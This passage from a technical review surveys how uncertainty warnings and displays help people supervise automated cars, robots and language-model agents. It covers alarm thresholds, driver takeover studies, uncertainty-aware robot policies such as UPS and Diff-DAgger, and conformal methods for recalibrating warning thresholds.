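Compared with the yes/no alarm at the low threshold, only the stricter yes/no alarm and the four-state alarm (counting silence as one state) helped students distinguish faults from false alarms. Students with the stricter yes/no alarm also missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. Students with the low-threshold alarm presumably ignored so many warnings that its extra detections did not help them. Raising the threshold may therefore work as well as adding levels for operators who cannot check warnings, and it is simpler.

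Stating a precise degree of certainty has a related weakness, because people do not combine it well with their own judgement. If a person and an aid have independent evidence, the best possible combination has an accuracy of

$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{person}}'^{\,2} + d_{\text{aid}}'^{\,2}} .$$

A person with a sensitivity ($d'$) of 2 and an aid with a $d'$ of 3 could reach 3.6 together. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a $d'$ of 3 and gave a yes/no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. The teams performed poorly, close to the predictions of the least efficient models of combining evidence. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. The teams did poorly mainly because participants made too little use of a very good aid, so a detector's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well the team will do.

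### Displays that show uncertainty continuously

A continuous display has no threshold, so the driver decides when uncertainty is high enough to matter. Two simulator studies from 2013 found that showing uncertainty could help drivers. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used a yes/no signal, a confused-looking face with open palms that appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. It increased the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used a scale of seven bars. Drivers who saw it spent longer than the control group looking away from the road and working on other things, but took over faster when they had to.

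The drivers relied on the automation as they should, relaxing when they could and paying attention when they had to. A later study, *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), found a less favourable trade-off. In it, 34 licensed drivers rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway for 20 minutes while searching for shapes on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in four steps, from about a kilometre to 91 metres. Half of the drivers saw a beating heart on the instrument panel, whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as visibility fell.

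At the end, in thick fog, the car signaled the driver to take control 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so simply swerving was dangerous.

| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

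The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the other two differences. The display therefore seems to have helped the drivers mainly by preparing them. In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, they spent 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the tablet than in the previous 40 seconds. The control group could see the same fog through the windscreen, but it barely changed where it looked, and its ratings of trust did not change with visibility.

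Drivers who used the display solved fewer search tasks even in clear weather, when it showed the lowest uncertainty, and reported more effort. They spent about 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at it, and several disliked having to check it constantly. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep checking it over longer periods if the car drove safely, and recommend displays that drivers can notice in their peripheral vision.

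The displayed heart rate also followed the visibility exactly, whereas a policy's uncertainty would sometimes rise for no good reason or stay low before a failure. A 20-minute drive with a single takeover can't establish whether drivers would still look up after a month of such readings. But in the group that had the display, trust rose step by step with visibility, which shows that people can use several levels of uncertainty when those levels are accurate.

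Drivers may also not need to check constantly if the system interrupts their other activity. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compared three designs for drivers watching videos in a simulator. One showed a bar beside the video, one paused the video when the system was uncertain, and one did both. According to a summary by Seeing Machines (2026), pausing the video led drivers to divide their attention between the driving and the video. Each pause is a warning, though, so false alarms could make this design as irritating as other alarms.

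### Warnings that say what is wrong

A warning can also identify the problem, so the operator knows where to look first. Keller and colleagues' separate scores for each input and VLA-TuG's failure types could both support such warnings. For example, a supervisor who learns that the reported gripper position is unfamiliar can check the gripper without watching the whole scene.

Naming a region in a warning saves the operator time only if the region is correct, and the agents in the power grid competition were poor at naming the right one. An engineer can test this separately from the warning itself by measuring how often the region is right when the warning is correct. If it is hardly better than a guess, leaving it out would be safer.

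More detail can also increase workload, particularly if a display lists the uncertainty of several functions at once. In an information-rich control room, operators may need less detail because they can compensate for a weak alarm design by changing how they gather information. Differences between designs can then be small even when operators strongly prefer one. Experiments that give students one gauge and one alarm may exaggerate the effects of design, because the students have far fewer ways to compensate.

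Working professionals sometimes abandon a correct decision when a computer gives them wrong advice. Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system did this in 6% of cases. The system gave diagnostic advice rather than alarms, but an operator could similarly abandon a sound plan because of a specific but mistaken warning.

### Takeover times and lead times

The drivers in Kunze and colleagues' experiment took a little over two seconds to touch the controls and longer to avoid the stopped car. Grewal and colleagues' longest lead time was three seconds, so a driver who needs 2.1 seconds for the first input would have 0.9 seconds left, or about 12 metres at 30 mph. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles did best only one second ahead, and with that much warning the car would leave the road before the same driver touched the controls.

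Drivers in everyday traffic would probably perform worse than the participants in this comparison, who had just practised emergency manoeuvres, knew that they might have to take over from the car, and got a clear, correct alert. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Eriksson's doctoral thesis, notes that exposure to automation slows drivers' reactions and that suddenly returning to driving sharply increases their workload.

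Frequent false alarms could add further delay. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students took 1.28 seconds longer to respond to a correct warning when the aid often gave false alarms than when it was perfect. If false alarms delayed a driver as much, the first input would come about 3.4 seconds after the warning, too late for a three-second lead time. The delay could be shorter for a driver, since glancing at the road may take less time than reading the gauge in the experiment, but a driver who looks up from a phone also has to work out what the warning refers to.

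There is a case for displaying uncertainty before it reaches the threshold for a warning, because this gives operators more time to prepare. Kunze and colleagues' display gave drivers 40 seconds of high uncertainty in which to prepare, while the takeover request gave them seven. Displaying a policy's uncertainty could also give drivers time to prepare when fog or snow builds up over minutes. No display could give the driver time to respond to a patch of ice that raises the uncertainty score only a second before the car slides, so the car needs an automatic response to failures of that kind, such as slowing down.

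### Reading a language model's confidence

A person who uses a language model usually gets no alarm and has to judge from the wording whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made this worse.

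The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. If a model gives its answers an average probability of 60% and readers give them 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Telling readers to subtract 25 points from every judgement would close the calibration gap in this example but leave the discrimination gap unchanged, because their judgements would stay in the same order.

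Steyvers and colleagues found that changing the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. This is encouraging because it means the model had useful information about its own errors that its usual wording left out. People routinely exchange this kind of information. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, points out that stated confidence helps groups combine what their members know and recognise which decisions to trust.

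But communicating confidence better helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. Language-model agents can state high confidence at the step where they make their first error, and a user who believes a clearly worded statement of 84% confidence would then be less likely to intervene. A user can also doubt a single answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may already have deleted a file. Experienced users of Claude Code often approve every action automatically, so a confidence statement attached to each action would not reach them unless the agent paused when its confidence was low.

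A trial could measure how much warnings help people who supervise robots or agents by randomly assigning the supervisors to see warnings or not, with the same policy and the same failures in both groups. It would need to count the failures that people prevented, the harmless runs they interrupted and the other work they completed. Other work matters because some of the harm from false alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment appeared only in the students' performance on the tracking task.

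## Handing over control and recalibrating afterwards

When uncertainty is high, the system can hand control to an operator, but it can also slow down, ask a question, try to recover by itself or stop. The right choice depends on what the policy lacks, how much time is left and whether waiting is safe.

| Response | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The danger is still ahead | Fast traffic is coming up behind |
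| Ask a question | The policy can do several things but does not know which one the user wants | The policy lacks the skill for the one the user chooses |
| Request a handover | The policy lacks a skill that the operator has | The failure comes before the operator can react |
| Recover alone | The robot can return to a situation it handles well | The mistake can't be undone, such as a broken glass |
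| Stop | Standing still is safe | The car is in the middle of a motorway |

Slowing a robot down gives its operator more time to take over. In *Design and Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Shared-Autonomy System*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) multiply each movement of a robot arm by $1/(1+u)$, where $u$ is an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The highest uncertainty therefore halves the arm's speed and doubles the time it takes to reach an obstacle. The researchers compared policies with and without this method in 30 test runs. Nine runs without it ended with the arm hitting itself or the limit of a joint, while every run with it finished. The method slowed the arm by a median of 40% in uncertain moments. The comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because the method also blends each new plan with the previous one.

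In *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021) let a simulated arm recover without human help. When its uncertainty over the last 0.8 seconds exceeds a threshold, the arm moves back to the least uncertain of its last 20 positions. It then chooses actions that a second network expects to keep uncertainty low. This raised the success rate from 69% to 82% for picking up a cube and placing it on a target, and from 53% to 62% for pushing the cube. Moving randomly for a second instead raised it to 74% and 60%, so part of the benefit seems to come from interrupting a movement that is going wrong. The abstract gives larger gains, 22 and 12 percentage points, because it compares the full method with a different network that did worse than this one when neither used recovery.

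### A question for ambiguity, a handover for missing skill

Suppose a user asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The robot can reach both holes but does not know whether the user is left-handed. It can find out by asking one question. If the operator took over instead, they would spend time steering an arm that could have done the job itself.

Suppose the user asks for the left hole, but the robot has only learned to use the right one. Asking the user a question wouldn't help, so someone has to steer the arm. A recording of this can teach the robot the missing movement.

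The spread of the robot's sampled actions would be misleading here. In the ambiguous case, the samples may split between the two holes, so the spread is high although the robot only needs to ask a question. In the other case, the samples may all go to the right-hand hole, so the spread is low although the robot needs to hand over control.

Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS), the method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* from February 2026, therefore compares the likely outcomes of the actions with the instruction:

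1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model predicts the camera images that each sequence would produce.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, and the system groups descriptions that mean the same thing.
4. A vision-language model estimates how likely each outcome is to be the one the user wants. It can also choose "none of the above".
5. The system keeps every option with a probability above a calibrated threshold.

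If a single action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in step 4. If all ten sequences lead to the right-hand hole, the model may choose that hole without considering that the user could be left-handed. UPS reduces this problem by having the model first list the user's possible intentions $\theta$ and then calculate

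$$P(y) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta),$$

where $y$ is one of the options. If the model thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the right-hand hole and a 30% chance that they mean the left-hand one, then "none of the above" gets about 30%. With a threshold of 20%, both options remain and the robot asks. If the user answers "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot requests a handover.

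### What the guarantee covers

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on 80 tasks where people labelled the correct options at every step. The score for each task is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. For a target of 85%, the system takes the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

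This guarantees that the remaining options include all the correct ones in at least 85% of new tasks on average, provided the new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and the predicted images and their descriptions are accurate. The guarantee does not limit how many questions the robot asks, since a robot that always kept every option would satisfy it and ask every time.

The paper also claims that the theorem ensures the robot acts correctly or seeks the right kind of help in 85% of cases, but the proof establishes less than this. If "none of the above" is the only correct option but the right-hand hole also remains, the guarantee holds, yet the robot asks a question when it needs to hand over control.

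### What UPS achieved

In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Vision-language model without calibration | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
| UPS after learning from interventions | 90% | 80% |

Most of the improvement with clear instructions came from checking the predicted outcomes, which the uncalibrated method also does. Calibration made more difference with ambiguous instructions. The increase from 50% to 65% is only three trials, but wrong actions fell from eight trials to two. In five other trials, the robot correctly asked for help instead. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so results may be worse when users phrase requests in their own way.

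UPS also needed less human control. On the cup task, people controlled the robot for 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene, and 16% for a method based on ensemble disagreement. On a harder task with a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Each question counts as one step in these figures, although answering it takes much longer than a robot step, and the work of labelling 80 tasks for calibration is left out. On the other hand, the figures also leave out the time that people spend watching under HG-DAgger.

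### Asking when the outcome could go either way

An agent that learns by trial and error can base its requests on the return, which is the total reward it collects from now until the end of the task. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to estimate the variance of its return and ask an expert when the variance is high. Many such agents already learn the expected return $Q$. Theirs also learns the expected squared return $M$, moving its estimate after each step towards

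$$r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q' + \gamma^2 M',$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $Q'$ and $M'$ are the estimates for the next step, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The paper's formula leaves out the $r$ in the middle term, presumably by mistake. The variance is then $M - Q^2$.

Suppose half of the attempts from a square next to a trap end with a return of 10 and half with −10. Then $Q = 0$, $M = 100$ and the variance is 100, so the agent asks for help. If every attempt from another square ends with a return of 8, the variance is $64 - 64 = 0$ and the agent continues alone.

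However, if every attempt ends with −10, the variance is also zero, so the agent would not ask for help even though it is certain to fail and an expert might save it. With only two outcomes, success and failure, a 90% chance of failure has the same variance as a 10% chance. A warning system would do better to use the probability of failure or the expected benefit of the expert's help.

Singi and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against agents that learned when to ask for help by calling an expert during training, with a small penalty for each call. Training each of these agents on the simpler maps took about 70,000 calls, while the variance method needed none. The two approaches did about equally well on a map with traps. On a map with a risky shortcut, the variance method did worse because its agent had learned to avoid the shortcut, while the other agent had learned that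 it could take it with the expert's help. On a map where the agent saw only its surroundings, the variance method did better when allowed three to eight calls.

### Learning from handovers

A handover also produces training data, because the operator demonstrates what to do in a situation where the policy was uncertain. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) used this idea in UAIL, a method for simulated driving described in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*. UAIL runs the policy 20 times with dropout, adds up the uncertainty over a short window and switches control to a human driver when the total is too high. Twelve people provided two hours of driving for UAIL and two hours for each of two alternatives, one that switched control at random and one that added random noise to the human's steering. Cui and colleagues also tried selecting data from old recordings instead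 of collecting new driving. Every version added the same amount of data to the same starting set.

| Added data | Infraction rate during collection | Success, familiar town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driving, random switching | 20% | 58% | 44% |
| New driving, random noise | 20% | 73% | 51% |
| New driving, UAIL | 14% | 74% | 61% |
| Old recordings, random selection | not applicable | 52% | 34% |
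| Old recordings with high uncertainty | not applicable | 68% | 51% |

UAIL made the time people spent driving safer and produced a better policy for the new town, but it did not reduce that time. Selecting uncertain scenes from old recordings saved more effort, and training on them worked as well in the new town as training on two hours of new driving with random noise.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets a policy act during training only if its ensemble agrees and its action is close to the expert's. The first check is needed because a policy can match the expert by chance in a situation it knows nothing about. In a pendulum test, checking for ensemble agreement confined the policy mostly to familiar states, whereas checking for similarity to the expert also let it act in scattered other states where the two happened to match. The method was designed to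 make training safer, and it saves no expert effort within a run. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that the expert has to supply an action at every time step, which is easy for a program but exhausting for a person.

Ensembles also trigger requests for help when either of two routes would work, because the members may pick different ones. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this for diffusion policies, which learn to remove noise added to recorded actions. It adds noise to the action the policy has just generated and measures the policy's error in removing it. The error should be low for an action on either of two familiar routes and high for an action unlike any in the training data. The robot requests help if the error exceeds a high percentile of the errors on the training data, usually at two checks in a row.

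The table compares policies trained on camera images in simulation, with the same number of expert demonstrations for every method.

| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Requests based on an ensemble | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 85% | 83% | 94% |
| Pushing an object, one expert | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing an object, two experts | 71% | 59% | 79% |
| Plugging in a charger | 49% | 37% | 84% |

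The experts' help was much more useful with Diff-DAgger. The advantage in expert time may be greater than the table shows, because an expert who takes over partway through a task has less left to demonstrate. The ensemble did worse than ordinary demonstrations on three of the four tasks, so asking for help at the wrong moments can be worse than not asking. When two experts turned the object in opposite directions, the ensemble requested help in only 29% of failing runs. Diff-DAgger requested it in all of them, but also in about half of the successful ones.

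### What would have happened without the takeover

Handovers make it harder to measure how accurate the warnings are, because once an operator takes over, nobody sees whether the policy would have failed. Suppose a system sends 100 warnings, operators take over after 90 of them, and 2 of the other 10 end in failure. The share of correct warnings could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 90 would have ended in failure, to 92%, if all of them would have. The 20% failure rate among the 10 remaining warnings may not hold for the 90, because operators probably ignored the warnings that looked least serious.

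The 20% applies to all 100 warnings only if the ignored ones were typical, for example because the engineer chose them at random. Even then, with only ten cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Ignoring warnings at random is also acceptable only where failures do little harm.

Simulated replay is a safer way to find out what would have happened without the takeover. The engineer recreates the moment of the takeover in a simulator and lets the policy continue, ideally many times. Lee, Kang and Kuo similarly ran their policy in simulation without any takeover to measure how well their requests predicted failure, so they saw both the request and the outcome. But recreating a real takeover is harder than running a test that starts in the simulator. A recording may not show how slippery a glass was, and it can't show how another driver would have reacted if the operator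 had not braked. The policy may also act differently on simulated images.

Alternatively, the policy can keep running without controlling the car while the operator drives. The system records what the policy would have done and compares it with the operator's actions. This uses real images and puts nobody at additional risk. But as in Hecker and colleagues' test on recorded drives, the policy's mistakes never affect the car's motion. A policy that steers half a degree too far might correct itself a moment later or drift off the road, and the recording can't show which. The comparison is most useful just after the takeover, before the operator's path moves far from the one the policy would have taken.

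### Why retraining invalidates old thresholds

After enough handovers, the engineer will want to retrain the policy on the data from them. A conformal threshold assumes that new runs and calibration runs are exchangeable, but the calibration runs came from the old policy. The new policy acts differently and encounters different situations, and its scores can have a different scale. Suppose the maximum score of successful runs was usually below 4, and the engineer set the threshold there. If retraining halves all the scores, an unusual run that would have scored 6 now scores 3 and produces no warning.

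Recalculating the scores on the old calibration runs with the retrained policy corrects some of the change in scale, but those runs don't include the situations that only the new policy reaches. Their scores will also be too low if the engineer has added them to the training data. The reliable solution is to record new runs with the retrained policy, including at least 19 successful ones for a false alarm rate of 5%.

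Diff-DAgger resets its threshold after every round of training, using errors on the training data. This needs no new runs, but it does not guarantee a false alarm rate. UPS also recalibrates after learning from interventions, so retraining every night would mean collecting a new set of calibration runs every day. It may be more practical to retrain less often.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

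Conditions can also change while the policy stays the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by adjusting the calibration after every observed outcome. They developed the method for ranges that should contain a future value, but it can also control false alarms. Let $\alpha$ be the target false alarm rate on successful runs, and set the threshold for run $t$ so that a share $\alpha_t$ of the maximum scores from past successful runs lies above it. After each successful run, the update is

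$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the run included a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is now the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A successful run without a warning raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025, so 19 of these cancel out one false alarm.

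The long-run false alarm rate approaches the target however conditions change. After $T$ runs, the difference is at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

which is $191/T$ in this example if $\alpha_1 = 0.05$. The guarantee is weak at first, since after 1,000 runs it still allows a difference of 19 percentage points. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound to $20/T$, but then two false alarms in a row push $\alpha_t$ below zero. The threshold becomes infinite, and the system sends no warnings for the next 18 runs, whatever happens in them. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size and lists several later versions that address this. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often uses only the most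 recent scores, which would also help remove those from an earlier policy.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock market volatility. It stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed calibration failed. In the stock market, the true value becomes known every day, whether or not the prediction was right, but when an operator takes over, $\mathrm{err}_t$ stays unknown because nobody knows whether the warning was false.

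Leaving out runs with takeovers would make the problem worse. If operators take over after 90% of false alarms, a 5% false alarm rate in 1,000 runs that would have succeeded anyway means 50 false alarms, but only five remain in the record. The observed rate is about 0.5%, so the update keeps lowering the threshold until the observed rate reaches 5%. By then, about a third of the runs that would have succeeded include a false alarm. Counting every takeover as a false alarm would instead raise the threshold after correct warnings, so the system would miss more failures.

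The engineer can avoid this by calibrating something that can be observed during a takeover, such as whether the operator's action falls within the range the policy predicted. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online calibration to intermittent feedback, and uses the resulting uncertainty to ask for more feedback when the expert's behaviour changes. This could keep the policy's predictions of the operator's actions calibrated after deployment. Calibrating the probability of failure would still require some runs in which nobody intervenes, either in simulation or where a failure does little harm.
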